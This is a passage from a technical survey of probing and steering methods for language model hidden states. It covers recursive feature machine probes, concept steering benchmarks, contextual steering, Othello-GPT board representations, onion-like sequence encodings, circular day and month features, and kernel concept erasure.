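In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) propose two requirements for a family of probes, rather than a limit on probe size. Two models can produce identical outputs with different hidden states. Lee and Kondor prove that, under mild conditions, an affine map, $h \mapsto Ah + b$ with $A$ invertible, relates the last-layer hidden states of two such models. If a family of probes can find a property in one model, it should be able to find it in the other, so the family should be closed under these maps. They also require the family to be shallow, meaning that every probe's score is a weighted sum of the same finite set of basic functions.

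A family of scores satisfies both requirements only if it consists of all polynomials up to some degree $\ell$. Linear probes with a constant term are the case $\ell = 1$. Polynomials qualify because substituting $Ah + b$ into a quadratic, for example, gives another quadratic. A Laplace bump such as $e^{-|x|}$ doesn't qualify, because stretching and shifting it gives infinitely many functions, none of which is a weighted sum of the others.

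Their experiments also show that a probe can be too flexible. They trained 30 linear probes on single words, applied them to a subject and a verb, and trained a further probe to predict from the 60 scores whether the two words agreed in number. With the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, AUROC was 0.755 for a linear probe, 0.872 for a full quadratic and 0.955 for a quadratic whose second-degree part is a single product of two linear scores. The full quadratic fitted its training data almost perfectly but generalised worse than the single-product version. On hidden states of 4,096 coordinates, the single-product version would need only about 12,000 coefficients, while a full quadratic would need millions.

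Agreement, like the trivia label, is defined as a product, so the linear probe's failure doesn't mean that Pythia encodes number nonlinearly. The quadratic probe combined number features that linear probes had already read from each word, which shows that even a probe from a principled family can compute a label instead of finding it in the representation.

By this standard, kernel, MLP and RFM probes are all unprincipled, but this is a weaker objection than it sounds. The standard excludes an RFM's family of functions because no finite set of basic functions generates it, and requiring a finite set is a decision about what counts as shallow. The family does survive a change of coordinates, because $M$ can absorb the map $A$. The theorem also concerns only what a family can express, and training can depend on the coordinates even for linear probes. Ridge regression penalises $\lVert w \rVert^2$,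 so stretching the coordinates changes which linear probe it selects, just as it changes the AGOP. Finally, the proof covers only the last layer, whereas most probes read earlier ones, where Lee and Kondor acknowledge that other symmetries could justify richer families.

### Controls on RFM probes

No published study appears to have run a control task or measured selectivity or description length for an RFM probe. Beaglehole and colleagues rely on held-out prompts and comparisons with linear probes. Pasternak's experiments with noisy labels come closest, since a predictor can fit wrong labels only by memorising them. His RFMs did much worse than neural networks, but they had almost no ridge regularisation and were learning modular arithmetic rather than concepts in hidden states.

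A control task for the two Newtons would be easy to build. Each section of the two Wikipedia articles could get a random label, with sentences from every section in both the training and test sets, so that a probe could succeed only by recognising the section. The important comparison would be between an RFM and its first round, which is a plain Laplace kernel, because reweighting might either discard the details that identify a section or find the directions that encode them. An online code would be just as practical, since it only requires refitting each probe on a few growing subsets.

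The expressivity objection is weakest against detectors that linearly combine one RFM direction per layer. By Cover's formula, an aggregator for 32 layers can separate only half of the random labellings of 66 prompts and almost none of the labellings of 400 prompts, so it has little capacity to memorise. The layer probes can still memorise their own training prompts, but a direction that reflects only memorised labels will not help an aggregator trained on other prompts.

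## Steering with RFM directions

Steering tests whether moving a model's hidden states along a direction changes its output. It adds a vector to the hidden state of every token while the model runs:

$$\tilde h^{(\ell)}_t = h^{(\ell)}_t + \epsilon\, v^{(\ell)} .$$

Here $v^{(\ell)}$ is the concept vector for layer $\ell$, and the coefficient $\epsilon$ sets the steering strength. Most work on RFMs steers nearly all layers at once. If adding a "Spanish" vector makes a model answer in Spanish, then something later in the model responds to that vector, which a probe score could not have shown.

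But the model does not necessarily rely on that direction in normal operation. Suppose a later layer computes $\max(0, h_1) + \max(0, h_2 - 5)$, and $h_2$ stays between 0 and 1 on all ordinary inputs. Then $h_2$ never affects the result on those inputs, yet adding 10 to it raises the result by at least 5. Large steering coefficients can push hidden states outside their usual range and cause effects like this one, which ordinary inputs never produce.

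Steering can't show that a concept is encoded nonlinearly. An RFM may fit a nonlinear function to find $v$, but steering then adds a fixed vector, as it would with a vector from linear regression. Comparing steering results therefore tests which method finds the more useful vector.

### Code, languages and the two Newtons

In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole and colleagues compared RFM, linear regression, logistic regression, difference in means and PCA on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. One task was to translate Python programs into JavaScript. Each training prompt contained a program and the first half of a translation, either into JavaScript (label 1) or back into Python (label 0). The test prompts asked only for a different version of a Python program, so the switch to JavaScript had to come from the JavaScript vectors. GPT-4o rated each output from 1 to 5, but an output counted as a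 failure unless it contained more JavaScript keywords than Python ones.

RFM did best overall, and all three regression methods beat difference in means and PCA. PCA produced no valid translations. To check the judge, the team tested 15 randomly chosen programs with the top rating. Fourteen ran and passed at least five test cases, and the other did so after the team removed an extra brace.

When the models were asked for another version of an English sentence, vectors from all five methods successfully steered them towards Mandarin, German or Spanish, with similar average ratings from GPT-4o. So RFM's advantage on code does not extend to every concept, even within the same study and with the same two models.

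The evidence on steering between Isaac Newton and Cam Newton consists of only a few sample answers from Llama. Asked what Newton is known for, the model steered with RFM's Cam Newton vectors described the quarterback's career. With PCA's vectors, it described him as an NBA champion with the Lakers, and with linear regression's, it credited him with both the laws of motion and the invention of baseball. When steered toward Isaac Newton with either RFM's or linear regression's vectors, the model answered a question about Cam Newton's accomplishments by describing the physicist. The team tuned the coefficient and the choice of layers for every method, but three prompts are too few to estimate how often each method works.

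Beaglehole and colleagues also trained an RFM on Amazon appliance reviews with ratings from 1 to 5. They then asked the models to review 100 "average" items. By varying the coefficient, they could move the mean rating to intermediate values as well as to the extremes. They present learning from graded labels as an advantage over logistic regression, PCA and difference in means. But linear regression can also use graded labels, so it would be the natural baseline.

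RFM directions can also steer music models. In *Steering Autoregressive Music Generation with Recursive Feature Machines*, Zhao, Beaglehole and colleagues (2025) trained RFM probes to recognise notes, chords and other attributes in the hidden states of MusicGen, a model that generates music from text. Their method, MusicRFM, adds the resulting directions during generation. It raised the accuracy of producing a target note from 0.23 to 0.82, while a measure of how well the music matched the text prompt changed by no more than about 0.02. These results compare MusicRFM with an unsteered model, so they don't show whether RFM directions work better than directions from a linear probe.

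### Detecting directions and steering directions

Vectors found by classification can also steer a model, which Beaglehole and colleagues call perhaps the most surprising aspect of these representations. English and Chinese are trivial to tell apart because they use different characters, but there is no reason in advance to expect the direction that separates them to turn one into the other. Their sketch of the problem shows two elongated classes that a line separates easily, but the direction that separates them differs from the one that would carry one class onto the other.

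A two-dimensional example shows how far apart the two directions can be. Suppose the hidden states of English sentences vary with a standard deviation of 10 in the first coordinate and 0.1 in the second, and the Chinese version of each sentence lies at the English one plus $(4, 1)$. The steering vector is then $(4, 1)$. The best direction for detection comes from the LDA formula,

$$\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0) = \begin{pmatrix} 4/100 \\ 1/0.01 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.04 \\ 100 \end{pmatrix},$$

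which points almost exactly along the second coordinate. In that direction the class averages are ten standard deviations apart, so a detector is nearly perfect. Along $(4, 1)$ they are less than half a standard deviation apart, and for normally distributed states the best threshold would be right only about 58% of the time. The angle between the two vectors is about 76 degrees. Adding one unit of the detecting direction to an English sentence would make the detector report Chinese, but the result would be 4 units away from the Chinese version of that sentence.

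With enough data, difference in means returns $(4, 1)$ here, and linear regression with a small ridge penalty returns the detecting direction. As the penalty grows, the direction from linear regression (with a constant term) turns towards the difference in means. A penalty chosen for prediction may therefore be too small for steering. An RFM that learned this label accurately would have its gradient along the detecting direction, so by this reasoning it should steer worse than difference in means. In the JavaScript results, however, the RFM steered better. The geometry explains why the two kinds of direction can differ, but it isn't enough to predict which method will steer a real model better.

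The training prompts may help explain why classification succeeds. In the language task, the positive examples end partway through a translation into the target language. The last token's hidden state therefore comes from a model about to write Chinese, and the probe learns to distinguish it from the state of a model about to write English. The resulting direction is closer to what steering requires than one that only recognises Chinese text.

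### The benchmark of 512 concepts

The largest comparison of extraction methods comes from Davarmanesh and colleagues, who reused 512 concepts from Beaglehole and colleagues. The concepts are fears, places someone loves, personas, fields of expertise and moods, with about 100 of each. Half of the 400 training prompts begin with an instruction to take on the concept. Earlier work took hidden states from the same token position at every layer, and Davarmanesh and colleagues suspected this choice mattered.

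In Llama 3.1 8B, every prompt ends with four tokens that introduce the model's reply: a marker that opens a header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a newline. All four come after the instruction, so they can carry information about it. Beaglehole and colleagues had used the closing marker.

The new method chooses one of the four at each layer according to attention. In each layer, a token takes in information from earlier tokens with weights that sum to 1. If $A^{(\ell)}_{t,j}(p)$ is the weight that token $t$ puts on token $j$ in prompt $p$, the method chooses

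$$t_\ell = \arg\max_t\ \max_p \sum_{j \in \text{instruction}} A^{(\ell)}_{t,j}(p) ,$$

which is the token whose total attention to the instruction reaches the highest value in any prompt. With four candidates and 32 layers there are $4^{32}$ possible combinations, far too many to test by steering.

For each concept, the steered model answered five questions, such as what the scariest thing in the world is, and GPT-4o scored each answer on whether it showed the concept. The table gives average scores, with the original labels of 1 and 0.

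| Method | Opening marker | "assistant" | Closing marker | Newline | Attention-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFM | 61.3% | 26.6% | 49.3% | 39.9% | 78.2% |
| Difference in means | 49.4% | 24.3% | 42.1% | 40.0% | 74.4% |
| PCA | 49.1% | 24.2% | 40.9% | 39.6% | 73.8% |
| Logistic regression | 55.1% | 26.8% | 44.6% | 41.5% | 69.7% |
| Linear regression | 34.2% | 27.3% | 40.2% | 34.6% | 50.8% |

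Token choice matters more than the choice between RFM and difference in means. Moving from the closing marker to attention-guided tokens raised RFM's score by 28.9 points and difference in means' score by 32.3. With attention-guided tokens, RFM led difference in means by only 3.8 points, and difference in means scored well above an RFM trained on any single fixed token. RFM was not the best method at the "assistant" token or at the newline.

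The best token depends on the concept. For fears, RFM scored 74.5% with the opening marker and 10.3% with the closing one. For moods, it scored 72.5% with the opening marker and 99.0% with the closing one. A researcher who tried only the closing marker might have concluded that Llama has no usable direction for most fears. In one example, the closing-marker vector was used to steer a model towards a fear of bacteria, and the model said that the scariest thing was a never-ending nightmare. With attention-guided tokens, it named tapeworms in contaminated water.

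Nearly all of RFM's 3.8-point lead over difference in means comes from one group of concepts, fields of expertise, where RFM scored 78.6% and difference in means 61.0%. Averaged over the other four groups, the lead is about 0.4 points, and on fears difference in means was ahead by 2.9 points. When Davarmanesh and colleagues chose tokens by average attention across prompts instead of the maximum, RFM dropped to 73.1% and difference in means to 66.3%, which widened the overall lead to 6.8 points.

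Linear regression reached only 50.8%, even with the better tokens. RFM scored 27 points higher, but difference in means and PCA, which are also linear, did almost as well as RFM, so the gap doesn't show that steering needs a nonlinear probe. Too small a ridge penalty may explain part of the regression's failure, since a larger one would have brought it closer to difference in means.

### What the percentages measure

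Davarmanesh and colleagues describe these scores as the share of concepts that the method can steer, but a concept can get partial credit, with 0.2 for each question on which steering succeeds. The 78.2% score is therefore roughly the share of successes across about 2,560 concept-question pairs.

For each question, the team also generated an answer at every coefficient on a list and kept the best judgement. The list for the original labels had six values from 0.55 to 0.8. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of success, six attempts would produce a score of 74%. Real attempts at neighbouring coefficients are less independent than that, but the scores still show what steering can do when a judge picks the coefficient afterwards, and overstate how often a coefficient chosen in advance would work.

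A repeat of the RFM experiment with a wider range of coefficients gives a rough idea of the noise. Because the score takes the best of several results, it could not have fallen if the answers and judgements at the old coefficients had stayed the same. It rose from 73% to 76% for fears but fell from 78% to 73% for loved places, so the generation or the judging evidently varies enough between runs to move a group's score by several points. The average over all groups stayed at 78%. A difference of 3.8 points is too large to ignore, but a difference that rests on a single group of concepts needs to be replicated.

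### Soft labels

The second change that Davarmanesh and colleagues made was to the labels. An instruction to act as someone afraid of snakes should affect the answer to "What is your greatest fear?" much more than the answer to "What color is the sky?", yet both prompts had the label 1. The new labels are soft. For a prompt with the instruction, the label is the chosen token's total attention to the instruction,

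$$y_p^{(\ell)} = \sum_{j \in \text{instruction}} A^{(\ell)}_{t_\ell, j}(p) ,$$

and for a prompt without it the label is still 0. The same prompt can therefore have different labels at different layers.

| Method (attention-guided tokens) | Labels of 1 and 0 | Soft labels | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFM | 78.2% | 94.8% | +16.6 |
| Linear regression | 50.8% | 83.5% | +32.7 |

Soft labels improved linear regression twice as much as RFM, and linear regression with soft labels beat RFM with the original labels. RFM with soft labels still did best, but RFM's lead over linear regression shrank from 27.4 points to 11.3. The original labels did no better on average with the wider range of coefficients used for soft labels (ten instead of six), so the extra chances to succeed don't explain the gain.

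The comparison leaves out difference in means, which had been RFM's closest rival. Davarmanesh and colleagues note that the method doesn't accept soft labels as it is usually written. It has a simple extension, however:

$$v = \sum_i (y_i - \bar y)\, h_i ,$$

where $\bar y$ is the average label. With labels of 1 and 0 this points in the same direction as the ordinary difference in means, and with soft labels it gives more weight to prompts that attend strongly to the instruction. Without a test of this vector, we can't tell whether RFM's remaining lead comes from fitting a nonlinear function or from the weakness of linear regression as a baseline.

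Soft labels were less reliable on larger models. On Llama 3.3 70B they raised RFM's score from 74.7% to 83.0%. On Llama 3.1 70B they lowered it from 83.0% to 72.5%, with drops in every group of concepts. With 1,200 training prompts instead of 400, soft labels scored 84.3% on that model, compared with 83.4% for the original labels. Davarmanesh and colleagues also rescaled the hidden states and the soft labels in the larger experiment, so the additional prompts may not fully explain the recovery.

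Their third proposal is a way to choose which layers to steer. They shuffle a token's attention weights 500 times and count how often its real attention to the instruction is significantly higher than chance. They average this over prompts and attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention layer) to score each layer. On 25 randomly chosen concepts, steering the highest-scoring layers worked much better than steering the lowest-scoring ones. However, the 8-billion-parameter model did best when they steered every layer they considered, while the 70-billion-parameter model did best with about 70 of its 80 layers and nearly as well with half. Because the ranking predicts the effect of steering and not just a probe's accuracy, it is some evidence that attention indicates where a concept is active.

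### Coefficients chosen in advance

A user has to choose the steering strength before seeing the answer. UC San Diego's announcement of the work by Beaglehole and colleagues, *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*, lists adapting the steering to specific inputs as a next step. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, first posted in April 2026, does this and also compares extraction methods under stricter conditions.

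It covers 11 tasks, including step-by-step arithmetic, translation, positive reviews and C++ code, on four models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. The prompts never state the desired behaviour. For ordinary steering, a search over ten examples picks one coefficient per task and model, and 50 new prompts test it. The proposed method, CLAS, instead computes a coefficient from each hidden state:

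$$\tilde h = h + (c^\top h + c_0)\, d .$$

The direction $d$ comes from a probe and stays fixed. Only the vector $c$ and constant $c_0$, which differ from layer to layer, are trained, using ten prompts paired with good answers. The table shows average accuracy over all the tasks and models.

| Direction | One fixed coefficient | Context-dependent coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| RFM | 66.2% | 79.3% |
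| Logistic regression | 68.0% | 76.1% |
| Difference in means | 66.6% | 76.4% |

Accuracy without steering is 23.4%, so all three directions work. With a fixed coefficient, RFM scored lowest of the three on three of the four models and second on the smallest. With CLAS, it scored highest on every model, though it tied with logistic regression on the smallest. The methods differ by about two or three points on average, while CLAS adds between 8 and 13. Each model's average is based on 550 answers, so differences of one or two points on a single model could easily be due to chance.

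The earlier example of a concept with strength $x_1^2$ suggests one way context could help. Adding $e_1$ weakens this concept in some hidden states, but a coefficient equal to $x_1$ moves $x_1$ from $-2$ to $-4$ and from $2$ to $4$, which strengthens the concept in both cases. It is unknown whether anything like this happens in the language models. A simpler possibility is that some prompts and layers need a stronger push than others. CLAS raised arithmetic by 34 points and translation by almost 22, but it gave little or no gain on positive reviews and elaborate vocabulary, where a uniform push would be expected to work.

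DSAS, an existing method that scales a single coefficient by the output of a logistic probe, did only about as well as fixed steering, so adaptation is not enough by itself. Its probe learns to detect when steering is needed, whereas CLAS learns coefficients that produce the right words. CLAS can also apply one direction with opposite signs within a single answer. In one test, the model returned a positive and a negative version of a document in separate fields and copied the original exactly into a third, which no fixed coefficient could achieve.

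None of these studies is independent of the original work. Radhakrishnan co-wrote all three language-model studies, and Beaglehole co-wrote two of them and the music study. This overlap makes the even result with fixed coefficients more credible, since the authors had no reason to favour RFM's rivals.

### Random and fine-tuned directions

*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* also includes a control that replaces the RFM vector with a random one, or with a vector that changes only the first coordinate of the hidden state. This control limits what successful steering can prove about a direction.

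| Direction | One fixed coefficient | Context-dependent coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| RFM | 66.2% | 79.3% |
| Random | 28.8% | 61.9% |
| First coordinate only | 25.0% | 61.4% |

With a fixed coefficient, the random direction barely improved on the unsteered 23.4%, which is good evidence that RFM directions have some special relation to the behaviour. With context-dependent coefficients, an arbitrary direction, the first coordinate at every layer, came close to the result for fixed RFM steering. On six of the 11 tasks, including arithmetic and translation, it was competitive with the RFM direction under CLAS. This coordinate is unlikely to represent all six tasks. For Llama 3.1 8B, CLAS trains about 131,000 parameters, which seems to be enough to learn useful steering coefficients for almost any direction.

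The RFM and random directions differ somewhat more in their side effects, measured by the drop in average accuracy over all 11 tasks, now with prompts that stated the task. When CLAS steered the models towards step-by-step arithmetic, accuracy fell by 3.1 points with the RFM direction and 11.8 with the random one. When it steered them towards refusing toxic requests, accuracy fell by 13.4 points with the RFM direction and 10.4 with the random one.

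The last comparison is with LoRA and ReFT, fine-tuning methods that train a small addition to a model and, in their simplest form, learn one output direction per layer. Trained on the same ten examples, they averaged 68.8% and 68.3% on the 11 steering tasks, slightly above RFM with a fixed coefficient. But their directions were poor detectors. A linear classifier given only the projection onto one direction averaged 95.4% accuracy with RFM directions, 71.7% with LoRA's and 69.9% with ReFT's, while random directions reached 66.8%.

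RFM and LoRA directions are nearly orthogonal. On Llama 3.1 8B, their average absolute cosine similarity was between 0.01 and 0.05, depending on the task, compared with about 0.012 for two random vectors with 4,096 coordinates. So in practice, as well as in principle, a direction can steer a model well and be nearly useless for detecting the concept.

The detection test is a little unfair to fine-tuning because it uses only the direction that each method adds to the hidden states. Both methods also learn a second vector that determines how strongly to add the first. ReFT applies this second vector to the hidden state, as CLAS does with $c$, and it might be the better detector. An RFM uses one vector for both detection and steering. These results show that the vector can do both well, but not that the model itself uses it for either.

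## Interventions on encodings that may be nonlinear

Steering can't show that an encoding is nonlinear, but other interventions come closer. Researchers can alter a hidden state until a nonlinear probe gives a different reading, or replace part of it with the matching part from another input, and then check whether the model's output changes as predicted. None of the experiments of this kind described here appears to have used an RFM probe, so we can only infer what one would find.

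### Othello: black and white, or mine and yours

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on transcripts of the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares, and each move flips the opposing discs that it traps in a line. The model was given only lists of moves, not the board or the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorised games don't explain this accuracy, because the error rate was still 0.02% when the team trained the model without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

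They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. At the seventh of eight layers, the error rates were:

| Probe | Trained network | Network with random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 22.2% | 28.7% |
| MLP | 1.7% | 26.2% |

The random network controls for computation done by the probe. Its hidden states also carry information about the moves, so an MLP that could easily work out the board from the moves should have done well on them too. But the MLP gained only 2.5 points over the linear probe on the random network, compared with 20.5 on the trained one. The control isn't perfect, since training may arrange the moves in a form that is easier to compute with.

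To test whether the model used the board, Li and colleagues ran gradient descent on the hidden state instead of on the probe:

$$h \leftarrow h - \alpha\, \nabla_h\, \mathcal{L}\big(p(h), B'\big).$$

Here $p(h)$ is the MLP probe's output, $B'$ is the board with one square changed, $\mathcal{L}$ is the probe's loss and $\alpha$ is the step size. They applied this update at the last token from the fourth layer onwards, then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on $B'$. The average number of errors fell from 2.68 to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that no legal game can reach. They concluded that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

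As the first section mentioned, it was the labels that made it look nonlinear. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg probed the same network but labelled each disc "mine" or "yours", relative to the current player. A linear probe with these labels was more accurate than the MLP with the old ones at every layer:

| Probe and labels | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 |
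|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 74.8% | 75.0% | 74.4% |
| MLP, black/white/empty | 88.6% | 97.5% | 98.3% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 94.8% | 99.0% | 99.5% |

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports nearly the same accuracies for the new labels. It also reports that a linear probe succeeds even on a one-layer version of the model.

Let $m$ be $+1$ for a disc labelled "mine" (the current player's) and $-1$ for one labelled "yours", and let $t$ be $+1$ when the current player is black and $-1$ when the player is white. The disc's colour is then $m \times t$, which no linear probe can compute from $m$ and $t$. The linear probe's 75% accuracy fits this explanation, because about 53% of squares are empty, and a probe that recognised empty squares and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 76% of the time. The MLP probe was probably more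 accurate on colours because it multiplied $m$ by $t$ itself.

In any given position, $t$ is fixed, so changing a disc from black to white is the same as changing its owner. The intervention with the nonlinear probe could therefore have worked because gradient descent on the MLP pushed the hidden state along the ownership direction, even though no one knew that direction existed. The intervention was good evidence that the model uses the board, but it didn't establish how the model stores it. Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding a linear probe's vector at each layer, which left 0.10 errors when they flipped a disc and 0.02 when they erased one, compared with 0.12 and 0.11 for the gradient method.

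They also found that in the second half of a game, the correct moves often became readable at an earlier layer than the complete board did, perhaps because simpler rules are enough when few squares are empty. Changing the board representation still changed the model's predictions late in the game, so the model may use more than one method to predict moves.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the work to seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5. An unsupervised method recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy, and the models had learned similar features. This strengthens the case that such models represent the board, but whether we call the representation linear depends on the labels. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a model that stores the square of a distance because Newton's law of gravity uses it. We could call this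 a nonlinear encoding of distance or a linear encoding of squared distance.

An RFM trained on black and white discs should behave as in the worked product case. Its full score could rival the MLP's, but neither its top direction alone nor a linear aggregator could. Unlike with the MLP, a researcher might be able to guess the better labels from its top two eigenvectors. If these spanned ownership and turn, a plot of the hidden states in that plane would show four clusters, with black discs in two opposite corners. The amount of data could be an obstacle, since even the linear probes needed about 100,000 training samples to converge, which is around the practical limit for solving a kernel system directly.

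### Positions stored as magnitudes

Changing the labels doesn't remove every apparent nonlinearity. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained gated recurrent units (GRUs) to read up to nine symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them. A GRU reads one token at a time and carries all information forward in a single hidden state.

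The team tested for linear storage with interchange interventions. These run the network on two inputs, replace part of one hidden state with the same part of the other, and check whether the output changes accordingly. To find which part to replace, they used a version of distributed alignment search (DAS), which freezes the network and learns a rotation of hidden-state space that gives each variable its own coordinates. The table shows how often each intervention produced exactly the predicted sequence.

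| Hidden units | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One subspace per position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| One subspace per pair of neighbours | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| One magnitude per position | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The largest networks keep each position in its own subspace, as the linear representation hypothesis predicts. The two smallest don't, although they repeat 95% and 97% of sequences correctly. Separate directions for 30 symbols at nine positions would take 270 directions, and these networks have at most 64 units. What they seem to do instead is give each symbol one vector $E$ and shrink it according to position $j$, roughly as

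$$h = \sum_j \gamma^{\,j-1} E[i_j],$$

where $i_j$ is the symbol at position $j$ and $\gamma$ is less than 1.

An example with a single number shows how this works. Suppose each symbol is $+1$ or $-1$, and $\gamma = 0.4$. The sequence $+1, -1, +1$ becomes $1 - 0.4 + 0.16 = 0.76$. The sign of 0.76 gives the first symbol. Subtracting 1 leaves $-0.24$, whose sign gives the second, and adding 0.4 leaves $0.16$, whose sign gives the third. The network decodes in much the same way. It outputs the dominant symbol, receives it back as input, removes its contribution and repeats. Csordás and colleagues call these "onion representations" because the network peels off one layer at a time.

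The hidden state here is a weighted sum of the symbols, yet no linear probe can recover all of them. Across the eight possible values, from lowest to highest, the second symbol is $-,-,+,+,-,-,+,+$. A linear probe applies a single threshold, which classifies at most six of the eight correctly. The third symbol changes sign at every step, so a single threshold does even worse on it.

The magnitude intervention replaces a symbol by adding the difference between two learned vectors, scaled for the position. It also worked on the large networks, which have linear subspaces, so its success alone doesn't identify the encoding. The case for magnitudes in the small networks depends on the failure of both linear interventions. A fault in the search is a less likely explanation for that failure because DAS did find subspaces for pairs of symbols in 64-unit networks trained without feeding the outputs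 back in. The magnitude intervention reached only 21% when fixed values replaced two of the learned scaling parameters.

A more flexible probe helped little. On the 64-unit networks, a linear probe recovered 1% of sequences and an MLP 4%, while a probe designed to decode and remove one symbol at a time recovered 97%. An RFM would probably fail much as the MLP did. It might decode the first symbol well, but each later position would require a narrower bandwidth and many more examples, because the label changes over ever smaller distances. The AGOP wouldn't help much, because every position uses the same directions.

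It is not known whether large language models store anything this way. Csordás and colleagues found it only in small GRUs, on a task that requires repeating symbols in order. They suspect that larger models might face similar pressure, because these models must fit many features into relatively few coordinates.

### Days and months on a circle

The circular days of the week come from Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude split in the first way, and breeds of dog in the second. A day $\alpha$ placed at

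$$\big(\cos(2\pi\alpha/7),\ \sin(2\pi\alpha/7)\big)$$

does not split, because each coordinate constrains the other.

They found such circles with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite hidden states as sums of a few learned vectors. They grouped the vectors that point in similar directions. GPT-2 and Mistral 7B both have circles for days and months. Mistral correctly answered 31 of 49 questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" and 125 of 144 similar questions about months. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10 right, which is about chance, although it also has the circles.

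At the token that names the day, Engels and colleagues moved the day to another point on the circle and set the rest of the hidden state to its average. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this had almost the same effect as replacing the whole hidden state with one from a prompt about the other day. When they tried points elsewhere in the plane, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

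They describe the circles as linear because each lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace, and as nonlinear only because each needs more than one dimension. A linear probe might not reveal anything unusual. If the seven days are the corners of a regular heptagon, a straight line can separate any one of them from the rest, so a linear probe can distinguish Monday from the other days perfectly. But if the label is the day's number, from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, the best linear function of the two coordinates explains only about 66% of the variance, because Sunday is next to Monday on the circle.

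An RFM trained to detect Monday should return a direction that points towards Monday, much like the linear probe's. An RFM trained on all seven days at once should return both directions of the plane, with similar eigenvalues, so keeping only the top one would discard one of the circle's two dimensions. Steering towards Monday with a fixed vector could work, but no fixed vector can move every day to the next, because the seven displacements average to zero.

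### Base-10 addition behind the circles

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B adds days and months as ordinary numbers rather than by rotating around the circle. Given "six months after August", it first computes $6 + 8 = 14$ and only later turns 14 into February.

DAS located the step at layer 18, at the prompt's last token. After this layer, swapping in a different answer worked almost perfectly, but probes for a circular arrangement of answers found nothing reliable at that token until layers 22 to 25. The next experiment swapped hidden-state subspaces between the month questions and plain sums. Inserting the result of $6+8$ into a month question tended to produce February, while inserting the result of "six months after August" into a sum produced 14, or sometimes 114. Swaps into sums gave the predicted number, or that number plus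 100, in over 60% of cases, and never a month. The sums 9 and 21 also stayed distinct, although both correspond to September.

Linear probes trained on ordinary addition recovered circular coordinates for the sum $n$, of the form $\cos(2\pi n/T)$ and $\sin(2\pi n/T)$, with periods $T$ of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Setting these coordinates to a new sum also changed the answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours, which were not in the probes' training data. However, this required scaling the coordinates up tenfold, so these features may not control the answer alone. Better evidence comes from switching off 28 neurons at layer 18 that write to the same coordinates, which cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the other neurons in that layer's MLP cut it only to 86%.

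This doesn't contradict the earlier interventions. Engels and colleagues changed the circle at the token that names the day, which changes the day used in the sum. Their results show that the models use the circle to identify the day, but not that the addition follows the circle's geometry. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, so Mistral may do the sum differently.

A nonlinear probe could mislead here. An RFM trained at layer 18 to predict the answer's month might learn that the sums 2 and 14 both mean February. It could then outperform a linear probe by carrying out a step that Llama performs several layers later. Testing the RFM on sums that weren't in its training data, such as 26, would help to detect this.

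### Erasing a concept with a kernel

Another kind of test removes information from a representation. If a kernel captures exactly how the representation encodes a concept, then removing the information that kernel can detect should prevent other predictors from recovering the concept. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas et al., 2022) tested this on gender in GloVe, an older collection of word vectors with one fixed vector per word.

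Their method is a game between an eraser and a predictor. In the linear version, the eraser picks a unit vector $w$ and removes each representation's component along it. The predictor picks weights $\theta$ to recover the label from what remains:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\lVert w\rVert = 1}\ \sum_i \ell\big(y_i,\ \theta^\top (I - ww^\top)\, h_i\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the prediction loss. The kernel version plays the same game on the longer vectors $\phi(h_i)$. Ravfogel and colleagues show that both $w$ and $\theta$ can be weighted sums of the training vectors $\phi(h_i)$, as in kernel ridge regression, so the game needs only the kernel. Played directly, though, it takes on the order of $n^4$ operations. They therefore used the Nyström approximation, which replaces the kernel matrix with one of lower rank. Each word gets a list of 1,024 numbers whose inner products approximate the kernel,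 and the linear game can run on those lists.

The edited kernel features then have to be converted back into an ordinary word vector, which can be impossible to do exactly. For example, suppose the quadratic kernel's features $(h_1^2,\ h_2^2,\ \sqrt2\,h_1h_2)$ are computed for the four points $(\pm1,\pm1)$, and the label is the product $h_1h_2$. Setting the third feature to zero gives every point the features $(1, 1, 0)$, which hides the label completely. But no vector has these features, because $h_1$ and $h_2$ would both have to be non-zero while their product was zero. Ravfogel and colleagues trained an MLP to find the best substitute vector.

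Before erasure, every kernel, including the linear one, predicted gender with more than 99% accuracy. The table below shows the accuracies after erasure. The second column is for a predictor with the same kernel and settings as the eraser, and the others are for predictors with different settings or of a different type.

| Eraser's kernel | Same kernel and settings | Polynomial | Laplace | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
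| Linear | 54% | 98% | 93% | 97% |
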